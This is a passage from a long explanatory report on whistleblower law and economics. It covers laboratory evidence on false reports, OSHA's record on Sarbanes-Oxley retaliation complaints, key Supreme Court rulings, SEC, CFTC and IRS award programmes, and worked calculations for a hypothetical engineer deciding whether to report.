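Critics of protection argue that an underperforming employee who expects to lose her job can file a complaint to save it. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite a study of New York City's administration by Anechiarico and Jacobs, who wrote that some poor performers would file claims "to keep their jobs as long as possible". Lawyers made similar remarks to the press after Sarbanes-Oxley. The law does little to discourage this, because whistleblowers need only reasonably believe their claim and rarely face penalties when it fails.

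The laboratory results show that protection can give employees an incentive to file false reports. When any report brought protection, less productive employees filed a false report in 81 per cent of the cases where the employer had done nothing wrong. Some productive employees did the same, though employers almost never dismissed a productive employee who stayed silent. Of the 44 students in the 2017 version who had played a productive employee with an honest employer, ten always filed a false report and 16 never did. The ten were more risk-averse on average, so they may have been protecting themselves against a very unlikely dismissal.

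Protection increased false reports even in a version of the game where employers had no business reason to dismiss anyone, because the replacement was no more productive than a weak employee. False reports rose from about 5 per cent to 61 per cent among less productive employees and 48 per cent among productive ones. Reporting of real misconduct also rose, from about half to more than 90 per cent. In this version employers with less productive employees cheated less, 32 per cent of the time compared with 50, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

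Outside the laboratory there is much less support for the objection. OSHA, which handles retaliation complaints under many American statutes, dismissed 56 per cent of the 27,921 it decided between 2006 and 2016, but that figure is weak evidence of how many of the original reports were false. OSHA was deciding whether the employer had unlawfully punished the worker, and a worker who truthfully reported a fraud can lose because she missed a deadline or could not show why her employer fired her.

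The unemployment benefit study offers better evidence, and it points the other way. If lower retaliation costs had mainly encouraged baseless complaints, OSHA would have received more complaints without finding more violations. In fact, it found more violations and imposed more penalties. The increase in violations does not show what share of the additional complaints were true, and some may have been groundless, but many were evidently useful to the regulator.

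The design of the game probably exaggerates the problem of false reports as well. A student who made one lost nothing and kept her wage. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in practice, because an employee who makes one may hurt her chances of finding another job or lose her colleagues' trust. Students made far fewer false reports under the strictest rule, where they gained nothing from them.

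### A few euros and a career

The students earned 21 euros on average for a session of about 140 minutes, including a 12-euro fee for turning up. The computer picked three of the 30 rounds at random for payment, at 15 points to the euro. A dismissed employee therefore lost about 2.70 euros, and only if the round counted. With a 30 per cent chance of dismissal, a productive employee without protection faced an expected loss of about 80 cents in a round that counted. She also had new partners in the next round, so no employer or colleague could hold a grudge.

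A real whistleblower can suffer losses for years, and a two-hour game reproduces none of them. Most of the named employees in the study by Dyck and colleagues reported some harm to their jobs. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos use court records, a professional networking site and background checks to examine the career, financial and social harm to up to 1,168 people who sued under the False Claims Act.

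The difference in stakes biases the results in both directions. Real employees have much more to lose, so without protection probably far fewer of them report than the 64 per cent of productive employees who did in the game, which leaves more room for protection to help. But protection in the game was perfect, because an employer could not dismiss a protected employee at all. A real employer can dismiss a protected employee and argue about the reasons later, and she may have to pay her rent without a salary in the meantime.

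## Does the protection hold when an employer retaliates?

An employee who says her company punished her for reporting fraud seldom wins a ruling. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, handles the first stage of retaliation complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. By its own count, it closed 803 of these complaints between October 2017 and September 2023 and upheld 9. Another 156 ended in a settlement. The record looks poor, although the settlements make it hard to judge how poor it is.

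### From complaint to courtroom

Ruth's company dismissed her in May, so she has until about November to complain to OSHA. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007), a law professor's study of the Act's first three years, describes what happens next. OSHA notifies the company and the SEC, and the company has 20 days to reply. OSHA dismisses the complaint without investigating unless the facts suggest that Ruth reported something the Act covers, that the company knew, that it then treated her worse, and that her report contributed to the worse treatment.

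Ruth has to prove less than most employees who sue. She must show that her report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, even if other factors mattered too. The company can still win by showing that it would have dismissed her anyway, but it needs "clear and convincing" evidence, which the Supreme Court has taken to mean that the claim is highly probable. If the company cut five jobs and put Ruth on the list partly because her report had annoyed the head of quality, it would have to show that she would very probably have been on the list without the report.

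If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, it can order immediate reinstatement, even while the company appeals. Either side then has 30 days to request a hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge, who considers the case afresh. Further appeals go to the department's Administrative Review Board and then to a federal appeals court.

Under the rules Moberly describes, OSHA had 60 days to issue its findings, but in fiscal 2005 it took 127 days on average. The law firm Ogletree Deakins puts the 2018 average, across all the whistleblower laws that OSHA enforces, at 272 days. OSHA had 76 investigators at the time, down from 100 in 2014.

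If 180 days pass without a final decision, an employee can take her case to federal court, and her employer cannot stop her. The 180 days include any hearing and appeal, so almost every employee who wants to go to court can do so. She then needs the time and money for a lawsuit.

### Why early complaints failed

Moberly collected every OSHA decision on complaints filed between August 2002 and July 2005, and every decision by an administrative law judge up to June 2006. Earlier studies of employment cases had mostly relied on published judgments, which cover an unrepresentative fraction of disputes. His coders recorded the reasons for each decision and agreed on 96 per cent of the entries in a sample of OSHA cases that they all coded.

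Of 491 employees who complained, 13 won at OSHA and 348 lost. One went to arbitration, and the rest settled or withdrew. Judges found for the employee in 6 of the 93 cases they decided. The Administrative Review Board was even less favourable at first. Accounting Today reported in *SOX whistleblowers open to retaliation* that the board had never ruled for a whistleblower and had overturned three of those six wins.

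Many of these employees lost before anyone decided why their employer had punished them. OSHA rejected half of the losing complaints at least partly because they fell outside the Act, for example because the employer was a private company or the employee had reported the wrong kind of misconduct. Judges did so in two-thirds of the cases they decided for employers. They also found that a third of the losing employees had missed the filing deadline, which was then only 90 days. In one case, the judge dismissed a complaint as late even though the employee had agreed not to file during settlement talks and the company had agreed not to object if he filed late.

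When OSHA considered whether the report had contributed to the punishment, it sided with the employee in only 10.7 per cent of cases, compared with 55.6 per cent for judges. Moberly concludes that OSHA was misapplying a burden of proof that favours employees, and he partly blames its regulations and tight budget. The gap is consistent with his conclusion, but the judges' figure appears to rest on nine cases, and employees who persisted as far as a hearing may have had stronger evidence.

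Employees did better under other laws than under Sarbanes-Oxley. Airline workers who reported safety problems won 9.8 per cent of the cases that OSHA decided, under the procedure that Congress copied for Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won 13 per cent of employment cases in federal court. Moberly warns that these figures cover different periods and kinds of dispute, but they weaken the argument that all workers who bring claims do equally badly.

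### The record since the reforms

Congress and the courts have since removed some of the obstacles that Moberly identified. In July 2010, Congress doubled the filing deadline to 180 days and made clear that the Act covers subsidiaries of public companies. In 2014, as National Law Review reported, the Supreme Court extended protection to employees of a public company's private contractors.

The share of decided complaints that OSHA upholds has barely changed. By the end of June 2010, just before the longer deadline took effect, the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010), a non-profit news organisation. That is a success rate of 2.3 per cent. In the six fiscal years to September 2023, OSHA upheld 9 and dismissed 466, or 1.9 per cent. Nine successes are too few to show that the rate has fallen.

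The table compares Moberly's figures with the most recent ones that OSHA breaks down by statute. Fiscal years end in September.

| Outcome at OSHA | Filed August 2002–July 2005 | Fiscal 2018–2023 | Fiscal 2023 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 13 (2.6%) | 9 (1.1%) | 2 (1.8%) |
| Settled | 57 (11.6%) | 156 (19.4%) | 17 (14.9%) |
| Dismissed | 348 (70.9%) | 466 (58.0%) | 73 (64.0%) |
| Withdrawn | 72 (14.7%) | 83 (10.3%) | 10 (8.8%) |
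| Employee moved the case to court | Not counted separately | 89 (11.1%) | 12 (10.5%) |
| Total | 491, including one sent to arbitration | 803 | 114 |

Employees are also filing fewer complaints. OSHA's figures show that it opened 235 Sarbanes-Oxley cases in fiscal 2008 and 106 in fiscal 2023. Companies may be retaliating less, employees may have heard how rarely complaints succeed, or more employees may be settling before they file.

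The Labor Department wants to take these cases away from OSHA. OSHA's fiscal 2027 budget request proposes keeping only complaints under the workplace safety act and passing those under 24 other laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, to a new Office of Civil Rights. OSHA argues that the other cases, about 30 per cent of the total, have slowed its safety work. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) quotes Richard Miller, a former labour policy director for Democrats on a House committee, who predicts that the transferred cases "are going to rot" in a smaller office with less money. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey, in *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, notes that the plan would move 38 of OSHA's 114 whistleblower staff, roughly in proportion to the caseload. But the programme is already short of staff, down from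 145 in 2023.

### What a settlement reveals

OSHA counts both upheld and settled complaints as "positive outcomes". By that measure, 21 per cent of the Sarbanes-Oxley complaints it closed between fiscal 2018 and 2023 succeeded, or 26 per cent excluding those that employees withdrew or took to court. But OSHA upheld only 1 per cent of all the Sarbanes-Oxley complaints it closed in those years.

Suppose 100 employees complain. OSHA upholds 2 complaints, 20 employees settle, and OSHA dismisses the other 78. We would see these same figures if only 22 employees had good claims and every one of them got something. We would also see them if 60 had good claims, but 20 of those employees settled for a few thousand dollars because they couldn't afford to wait, and OSHA wrongly dismissed 38.

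To tell these situations apart, we would need to know how much the employers paid. Moberly asked the Labor Department for the amounts but had not received them when his article appeared. *Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations Under the Whistleblower Protection Program* (2010), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, gives a discouraging hint. It found that 21 per cent of complaints under three laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, ended in settlements, and described the sums as generally minimal.

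Employers also settle cases they have won at OSHA. In Moberly's data, 17 per cent of those cases later settled, a higher share than settled before OSHA decided. An employer may pay a small sum to avoid an expensive hearing, or to keep an accusation of fraud out of the news, even if the accusation is false. An employee who has just lost may also accept less.

Even the number of settlements is uncertain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined cases closed under all of OSHA's whistleblower laws in fiscal 2007. OSHA's data showed favourable outcomes in 21 per cent of them, but GAO found errors in how staff had recorded settlements and thought the true share might be about 19 per cent.

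Some of the complaints OSHA dismisses may have merit. About 80 per cent of the investigations the inspector general audited lacked at least one of eight essential steps, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*. The audit covered the year to October 2009, and OSHA may have improved since, but poor investigation could still partly explain a low success rate.

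### Telling the boss is not enough for Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 seemed to offer a way around these problems. It lets a whistleblower sue in federal court without going to OSHA first, gives her years to do so, and doubles her back pay. For several years, it was unclear whether these protections covered employees who had reported only to their own company. A 2011 SEC rule included them, but federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the rule was valid.

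In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not cover employees who have not reported to the SEC, because the law defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to it. Paul Somers, a vice-president of a property company, said that it dismissed him after he told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. He had not contacted the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

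Somers's main argument was that the ban on retaliation refers to reports that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, which include reports to a supervisor. The government, which supported him, argued that the narrow definition would leave that clause with almost no effect. The Court answered that the clause still protects someone who reports to both the SEC and her manager, even if the company punishes her only for telling the manager. It also reasoned that Congress had written Dodd-Frank to encourage people to report to the SEC.

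As a result, an employee who reports internally first, as most do, has only the Sarbanes-Oxley remedy until she contacts the SEC. A careful lawyer would tell Ruth to send the SEC a tip before she speaks to the head of quality, or on the same day. The ruling gives employees a reason to go outside the company earlier than many managers would like.

### An employer's motive

Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage securities for the bank UBS. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his research, and UBS dismissed him in 2012. He complained to the Labor Department, waited 180 days and sued. According to the legal blog Employment Law Worldview, the judge told the jury that Murray's report to his supervisor was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The jury found for Murray. He was awarded $653,300 in back pay and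 $250,000 for other harm, plus $1.77 million for legal fees and costs, according to the law firm Miller Nash.

In 2022, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find that UBS acted with retaliatory intent. Other appeals courts did not require this, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the requirement in February 2024. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, the Court held that a whistleblower must prove that her report contributed to the employer's action, but need not prove retaliatory intent.

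The distinction matters when a manager bears no grudge. Suppose Ruth's manager admired her honesty but dismissed her because customers had become nervous about a supplier whose staff talked to inspectors. Under the appeals court's rule, she might have lost, because he had no wish to punish her. Now she wins unless the company can clearly show that it would have dismissed her anyway. The ruling may also help whistleblowers under other federal laws, since the law firm Morrison Foerster counts about a dozen that use the same standard (*Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff*, 2024).

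The ruling does not help an employee who files late or whose report falls outside the Act. It also did not secure Murray's award. In February 2025, the same appeals court threw out the verdict again, by two votes to one, because it found that the words "tended to" in the jury instructions had made his case too easy to prove, and he faced another trial thirteen years after UBS dismissed him.

### Defence contractors and British workers

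Ruth can also complain to the Defense Department's Inspector General under the defence contractor statute, where the burdens of proof are similar. The inspector general has 180 days to investigate, plus up to another 180 if Ruth agrees. Only the head of the agency, not the inspector general, can then order the company to act, and must decide within 30 days of receiving the report. If the agency refuses to help or fails to act in time, Ruth can sue. The three-year deadline for complaints makes it easier to avoid filing too late, as many employees in Moberly's study did, but an official must still investigate before she can sue.

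In Britain, a worker takes her claim straight to an employment tribunal, without an agency investigating first. If her employer dismissed her, she wins only if the report was the sole or main reason. In the example of the five job cuts, Ruth's report was one reason among several, so she could win under Sarbanes-Oxley but would probably lose in Britain. Workers who suffer something short of dismissal, such as a blocked promotion, face an easier test, since the report need only have materially influenced the employer.

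In Britain, a dismissed whistleblower can ask the tribunal to order that her pay continue until the hearing. But she must apply within seven days of losing her job and show that she is likely to win, which is difficult for someone who has only just started looking for a lawyer.

### What the right is worth to Ruth

Ruth's earlier calculation assumed that a ban on retaliation would halve both her 30 per cent chance of dismissal and her $100,000 loss if dismissed. Halving the loss now looks generous, because about one in five Sarbanes-Oxley complainants wins or settles at OSHA. If a successful complaint recovers half of her loss, filing one is worth $10,000 to her on average, so her expected loss if dismissed is $90,000 rather than $50,000.

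With a 15 per cent chance of dismissal, the expected cost of reporting is then $13,500, not $7,500. She would report if getting the valves tested were worth at least $27,000 to her, compared with $15,000 under the generous assumption and $60,000 with no ban. If the ban did not make dismissal less likely, the figure would be $54,000. Most of the benefit therefore comes from employers deciding not to retaliate, rather than from compensation afterwards.

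One in five is an average over strong and weak complaints, and Ruth has documents, so her chances may be better. Some employees will also have obtained money through court cases, which OSHA's figures omit. Even a company that expected to win might hesitate to dismiss her. It would have to pay its own lawyers and, if it lost, hers as well, which in Murray's case came to almost twice the award. It might also worry about the publicity. Moberly's data cannot show how often companies hold back for such reasons, because managers who leave a whistleblower alone do not appear in the files.

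## Do rewards bring in more and better information?

A reward can leave a whistleblower better off than before she reported, while a ban on retaliation can at best restore her earlier position. The best evidence on rewards comes from American fraud suits. People sued more often once they could expect more money, and the extra suits do not seem to have been worse than the usual ones. It is less clear how much the government's information improved, and most people who send a regulator a tip never receive a reward.

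### How the SEC sets an award

Under Dodd-Frank, a whistleblower receives 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million, and she can stay anonymous until payment if she has a lawyer. To qualify, she must volunteer original information, meaning something she knew herself or worked out by her own analysis, before investigators ask her about the subject.

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the whistleblower's share rises with the importance of her information and the help she gives, such as explaining a complicated transaction or naming witnesses. It can also rise if the misconduct is still harming investors, if it happened abroad, where it is harder to detect, or if she used her company's own reporting system. It falls if she delayed unreasonably, took part in the misconduct or interfered with the company's system.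 In the year to September 2025 the SEC cut eight awards for delay, four for taking part and none for interference.

Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 per cent if the largest possible award is $5 million or less and none of the negative factors applies. It can award less if she gave little help or if paying so much would be against the public interest. The largest possible award reaches $5 million when the SEC collects about $16.7 million.

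SEC whistleblower awards depend on the agency collecting money from the wrongdoer. In September 2025 the SEC recognised a whistleblower who had explained transactions, identified witnesses and helped staff prepare subpoenas, but it paid no award because it had collected nothing.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, runs a similar programme with the same threshold and award range as the SEC's. It has adopted the SEC's 30 per cent presumption, effective 16 October 2026. National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026) reports that the agency expects the new rule to cover about 82 per cent of successful claims and hopes to use the staff time saved on larger cases.

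### One award for every 400 tips

The table's figures are from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). Fiscal years end in September. The last column shows the penalties and repaid profits that the SEC obtained, with adjusted figures in brackets. The 2026 adjustment, for example, leaves out $235 million already satisfied through other authorities' cases.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Total awarded to whistleblowers | Enforcement actions | Money ordered (adjusted) |
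|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 | $8.1 billion ($3.6 billion) |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 | $17.9 billion ($2.7 billion) |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 | $1.1 billion ($0.9 billion) |

The 2026 awards went to 65 people, or one for every 400 tips received that year. This comparison is rough because cases take years, so the awards relate to much older tips. A few people can also distort the count. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips and about 12,000 of the 2025 tips. Without them, the number of tips rose by half instead of an eighth, from roughly 10,000 in 2024 to 15,000 in 2025, and the SEC made one award for every 310 or so tips in 2025.

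People who get as far as claiming an award have better odds. In 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and refused 275, so about 15 per cent succeeded. Some of those refused had sent information that investigators never received or never used.

Smoak (2026), writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, says in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that the agency has become "more stingy" despite the rebound. The fall in enforcement may matter more to future whistleblowers than the percentages do, because a tip can earn money only if the SEC brings a case, and it brought fewer than half as many in 2026 as in 2023. Awards lag behind cases, so much of that fall probably does not show in the award figures yet.

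At the CFTC, awards are rarer and more uneven. *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025* (Schmitt, 2026) reports 1,697 tips and two awards in fiscal 2025, worth $4.6 million, from sanctions of about $16 million. In 2026 the CFTC announced five awards worth over $8 million in June and ten worth over $150 million in September. In November it divided another $11 million or more among 14 people, according to *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (Claims Journal, 2026).

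A&O Shearman's *CFTC Adopts 30 Percent Presumption For Smaller Whistleblower Awards* (2026) reports that the CFTC has awarded whistleblowers more than $580 million since 2014, in cases with over $5.1 billion in sanctions. The awards equal about 11 per cent of the sanctions, close to the legal minimum, though the $5.1 billion may include unpaid fines.

### When appeals courts raised the stakes

Neither agency's figures show whether money leads more people to report, because every potential whistleblower faces the same rules at the same time. False Claims Act suits offer a better test. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied 5,138 such suits filed between 1994 and 2012 in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (2021), the published version of *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*.

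The 94 federal district courts in the United States are grouped into 12 regions called circuits, and an appeals court's ruling binds only the district courts in its own circuit. The same fraud could therefore be worth more to a whistleblower in one state than in another. Three rulings created such differences. In 1994 the appeals court for California and other western states ruled that the Justice Department could not veto a settlement in a case it had declined to join. A company could then offer the whistleblower more money for a wider release from future claims. In 2002 another appeals court allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint, and in 2007 a third upheld penalties far larger than the government's loss.

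Dey and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare the affected circuits with the others. Affected and unaffected courts had followed similar paths before the rulings. Three randomly chosen judges decide each appeal, so the rulings are unlikely to have resulted from a local rise in fraud. Settlements grew after the rulings, which confirms that the expected payment had risen.

After a ruling, whistleblowers filed 6.9 per cent more suits in the affected courts. Filings in other courts did not fall, which suggests that whistleblowers were not just moving suits from one court to another, as they can when a company operates nationally. The Justice Department also spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average suit. The share of suits it joined rose by 3.2 per cent and the share that settled rose by 3 per cent, though both figures are presumably percentage points.

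Dey and colleagues infer that the additional information was valuable, because the department would have dismissed worthless claims quickly. The rise in filings is convincing evidence that money motivates whistleblowers to file. The evidence on the quality of their information is weaker, because the rulings also changed how the department and the companies behaved. Dey and colleagues themselves note that once the department lost its veto in the western states, it had a new reason to join cases there, which was to stop whistleblowers and companies from making deals at the public's expense. A company facing larger penalties also has more reason to settle any suit, old or new.

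A rough calculation suggests that some of the increase in settlements probably came from companies settling ordinary suits more readily. Suppose 28 of every 100 suits settled before a ruling. Afterwards there are about 107 suits, of which 31 per cent, or 33, settle. If the rulings had no effect on the original 100, five of the seven extra suits must have settled, which is far above the usual rate. Still, if the extra suits had all been baseless and nothing else had changed, the share that settled would have fallen to 26 per cent. The results don't support the fear that larger rewards mainly attract bad cases.

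About 2,500 suits from the same years, roughly a third of the total, were still secret and are missing from the data. Many of these were probably recent cases under investigation, so the study is weaker evidence about the last few years of its period.

### What happened to the people who sued

In their complaints, more than a third of the whistleblowers said that the company had fired them, about 16 per cent reported harassment, and only 21 per cent reported no retaliation. Most companies ignored the problem when employees raised it, and the company opened an internal investigation in only 6 per cent of cases. These are one side's accounts in a lawsuit, and employees whose companies listened and fixed the problem had little reason to sue.

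Dey and colleagues used a professional networking site to trace the careers of 89 of these people, who on average found new work within about a year. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52 per cent and worse for 10 per cent, while 21 per cent became self-employed. By their latest job, on average eight years after the suit, 58 per cent had a position at least as good as the one they had lost. These figures may be too favourable, because people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile.

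For a larger group, the researchers used public records to compare each whistleblower with a colleague of the same sex and similar age who had held a similar job at the same company. One, five and ten years after the suit, whistleblowers' annual income was between 7.3 per cent ($5,500) and 8.6 per cent ($6,500) lower. They were also more likely to face court judgments and claims on their property at first, but no more likely to go bankrupt. Divorce and trouble with the law were about as common in both groups.

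The income figure is the median income of the neighbourhood where the person lived, not their actual pay. Someone who took a 30 per cent pay cut but kept the house would show no loss, so the estimate of lost income is probably too low.

The researchers compared this loss with an expected reward of about $140,000, roughly three years' pay for an ordinary employee. At $6,500 a year, the loss would take more than 21 years to exceed the reward. But the reward is an average, and fewer than 30 per cent of the suits settled. Most whistleblowers therefore received little or nothing while bearing the same risks to their careers, an outcome many employees could not afford.

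### Money and conscience

Ruth's earlier decision can include a reward by adding one term. She reports if

*q* × *V* + *s* × *R* > *p* × *L*

where *s* is her chance of receiving an award and *R* is its size. As before, *q* × *V* is the expected value to her of stopping the wrongdoing, and *p* × *L* is the expected cost of retaliation.

In *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (2009), Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur assume that people report for reasons other than money, such as to clear their conscience, to help society or to punish an employer they resent. In their model, how keenly an agency should follow up tips depends on which motive is most common. An agency that hears mainly from people who want revenge, for example, has more reason to be selective.

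Yehonatan Givati's *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016) focuses on the size of the reward. A larger reward gives an employee more reason both to report real wrongdoing and to invent it. The best reward therefore depends on how much an honest whistleblower stands to lose by reporting and how likely a false accusation is to succeed. Where investigators are good at spotting lies, the state can safely offer more.

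These models treat conscience and money as separate motives that add up. In practice, a payment may make a principled act feel like a sale and so reduce *V*. Suppose the expected cost of reporting is $13,500, and Ruth thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of getting the valves tested, which is worth $30,000 to her. She reports, because $15,000 is more than $13,500. Now the state offers a 10 per cent chance of $5,000, and the offer makes her feel mercenary enough to cut *V* by a fifth. Her expected benefit falls to $12,500, including $500 from the award, and she stays silent. The same chance of a $500,000 award would add $50,000, far more than the $3,000 lost through the lower *V*.

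This may be why offers of money sometimes backfired in Feldman and Lobel's surveys. They found that money was unnecessary or even harmful where people already felt a strong moral duty, but decisive where they did not. The American programmes are designed to avoid very small rewards. Ten per cent of $1 million is $100,000, so an SEC award should be substantial unless the agency fails to collect the penalties.

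In the published version (2020) of their laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo also examined the effect of public judgement. Participants who expected to be judged reported more when the public understood the harm the misconduct caused, and less when it did not. An accountant who exposes a misdated invoice may therefore need a financial reward more than a nurse who exposes patient abuse, because the accountant can't count on public approval as the nurse probably can.

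### Do rewards attract false tips?

In 2014 Britain's financial regulators advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers, partly because they saw no empirical evidence that payment raised the number or quality of reports. In *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021), a review of the research, Nyreröd and Spagnolo argue that much of the case against rewards, including some claims by public authorities, has no empirical support or contradicts the evidence.

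There are good theoretical reasons to doubt that rewards encourage fabricated tips. In the laboratory game by Mechtenberg and colleagues, protection attracted false reports because an employee could keep her job just by filing one. A reward comes only after a case succeeds. To profit from a lie, a tipster would need the SEC to investigate, win sanctions of more than $1 million and collect them from a company that had done nothing wrong. Dodd-Frank also denies awards to anyone who knowingly lies to the SEC, and lying to a federal agency is a crime.

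False or useless tips can still waste time. In 2025 the SEC permanently barred five people who had each submitted at least three frivolous award claims. Such bars deter people from claiming a share of cases they had nothing to do with, but they do not reduce the number of tips that staff must read. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that lawyers for whistleblowers attribute a surge in tips to artificial intelligence and expect that some may lead to "compelling" cases. If software also makes weak tips easier to write, screening will take more staff time even if nobody lies.

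### Do employees go over the company's head?

Companies complain that rewards tempt staff to take a problem straight to the government when a manager could have solved it sooner. Stubben and Welch (2020) show why this would be a loss. They analysed records from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other firms. Among public companies, hotline use that was higher by a typical amount (one standard deviation) was associated with about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and about 20 per cent less paid in settlements over the next three years.

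The hotlines may not fully explain the result, because a company with decent managers may both receive more complaints and do less that people can sue it for. Even so, the study contradicts the common assumption that a busy hotline is a sign of a bad company.

There is little evidence that rewards draw people away from internal channels. When the rulings studied by Dey and colleagues raised the expected payment, the share of whistleblowers who had told their company before suing did not fall. The SEC also encourages internal reporting by raising awards for people who do it and by treating those who contact the agency within 120 days of an internal report as having reported on the earlier date. The Supreme Court's decision that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have gone to the SEC is a stronger incentive to report externally, and it would remain if the rewards disappeared.

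### Do the lawyers take over?

Alexander Platt's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023) uses records obtained under freedom of information law to examine who receives SEC whistleblower awards. Platt found that awards went disproportionately to whistleblowers with lawyers, and that a small group of lawyers who appear repeatedly, some of them former SEC officials, did especially well. He argues that the SEC has in effect handed part of a public function to private firms that work in secret and face little supervision. The rules that hide a whistleblower's identity also make it hard for outsiders to see which lawyers benefit and why.

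Useful screening by lawyers could explain some of this pattern. A lawyer who earns a fee only if the client wins has good reason to turn away weak cases and present strong ones clearly, which saves the agency work. But the pattern would also appear if SEC staff gave more attention to former colleagues. Award totals cannot separate the two explanations. A fairer test would compare tips of similar quality with and without a well-known lawyer, but only the SEC has the files needed to do this.

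If Platt is right, those who lose out are largely people like Ruth, who has good documents but may not know whom to call. Law firms that earn fees from awards also publish much of the commentary on the programmes, which influences public discussion of them. Constantine Cannon, one such firm, calls the SEC programme "wildly successful" because it has paid more than $2 billion to roughly 450 people.

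### A mid-career engineer does the sum

Ruth earlier put the cost of losing her job at $100,000, but the findings on whistleblowers' careers allow a fuller estimate. Suppose she is 45, earns $100,000 a year and expects to work for 20 more years. Suppose also that the company misled investors about the valve tests, so she can report it to the SEC. Reporting lowers her pay by 8.6 per cent for the rest of her career, and there is a one-in-three chance that she spends a year without work. Money is worth 3 per cent less to her for every year she waits for it.

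If the SEC collects $10 million, the whistleblower would presumptively receive 30 per cent. Her lawyer takes a third of that, and the money arrives after six years. This calculation excludes tax, unemployment benefits and any compensation for retaliation.

| Item | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pay | $8,600 a year for 20 years | −$128,000 |
| Time without work | one-third of $100,000 | −$33,000 |
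| Award, if it comes | $3 million, less the lawyer's third, after six years | +$1.67 million |

Reporting pays for itself if Ruth's chance of an award is above $161,000 ÷ $1.67 million, or nearly 10 per cent. At the average rate of one award for every 400 tips, the chance of an award is worth only about $4,200. She has documents and a lawyer willing to take her case, so her chances are far better than average, but they would have to be nearly 40 times the average for her to break even.

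The chance of success she would need depends heavily on the assumptions. If the SEC gave her an award of only 10 per cent because she had waited too long, she would need a 29 per cent chance. If anonymity halved the expected harm to her career, a 5 per cent chance would be enough.

Whether a reward would cover Ruth's losses also depends on her salary. The average reward of $140,000 in False Claims Act cases is less than her expected loss of $161,000. For someone on $50,600, the typical pay that Dey and colleagues use for comparison, the same method gives a loss of about $82,000, which the average reward would more than cover. A reward set as a fixed percentage of the fine does not depend on what the whistleblower gave up, so a well-paid engineer with a small case may lose money while a junior clerk with a large one becomes rich.

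Ruth also wants the valves tested. If testing is worth $60,000 to her and her report has a 50 per cent chance of bringing it about, that adds $30,000 to the expected benefits of reporting. The chance of an award she needs for reporting to be worthwhile then falls from nearly 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

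## What has the tax informant programme collected, and how slowly?

Ruth's calculation assumed that she would receive an award after six years. People who report tax fraud to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) usually wait much longer. *FY 2024 at the IRS Whistleblower Office*, a summary by the Anti-Fraud Coalition, which supports whistleblowers, puts the average wait for awards paid in the year to September 2024 at 10.87 years when the law required a payment and 9.8 years when it did not. The programme has collected billions of dollars, but nearly all claims end without an award.

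### What Congress changed in 2006

Until 2006 the IRS could pay informants but did not have to. That year Congress required it to pay awards of 15 to 30 per cent of the money collected in cases above a threshold, now $2 million. Congress also created a Whistleblower Office to handle claims and let whistleblowers appeal to the US Tax Court. For an award to be compulsory, the information must have contributed substantially to the collection of money, and a taxpayer who is an individual must have earned more than $200,000 in one of the years concerned. Awards in smaller cases remain discretionary.

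Congress later widened the pool of money from which the office calculates awards. Since 2018 the pool has included penalties, interest, criminal fines and sums collected for breaches of reporting rules.

The Tax Court can review an award, but it cannot order the IRS to audit anyone. A tax whistleblower also cannot take the case to court herself, as Ruth could with her pressure-test certificates, because the False Claims Act excludes federal tax. New York's tax whistleblower law allows such suits over state tax, but elsewhere a tip about unpaid tax brings in nothing unless tax officials decide to use it.

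### One claim, step by step

Suppose Daniel, an accountant at Ruth's company, finds that the company underpaid its tax by $4 million by inventing expenses. With penalties and interest, it owes $6 million. He fills in Form 211, signs it under penalty of perjury and sends it to the Whistleblower Office.

The office gives Daniel's claim a number. This took 14 days on average in fiscal 2024, according to the IRS Whistleblower Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Staff in the IRS division that would audit the company then decide whether the information is worth pursuing, and most claims end there. If they send it to auditors, the office must tell him within 60 days.

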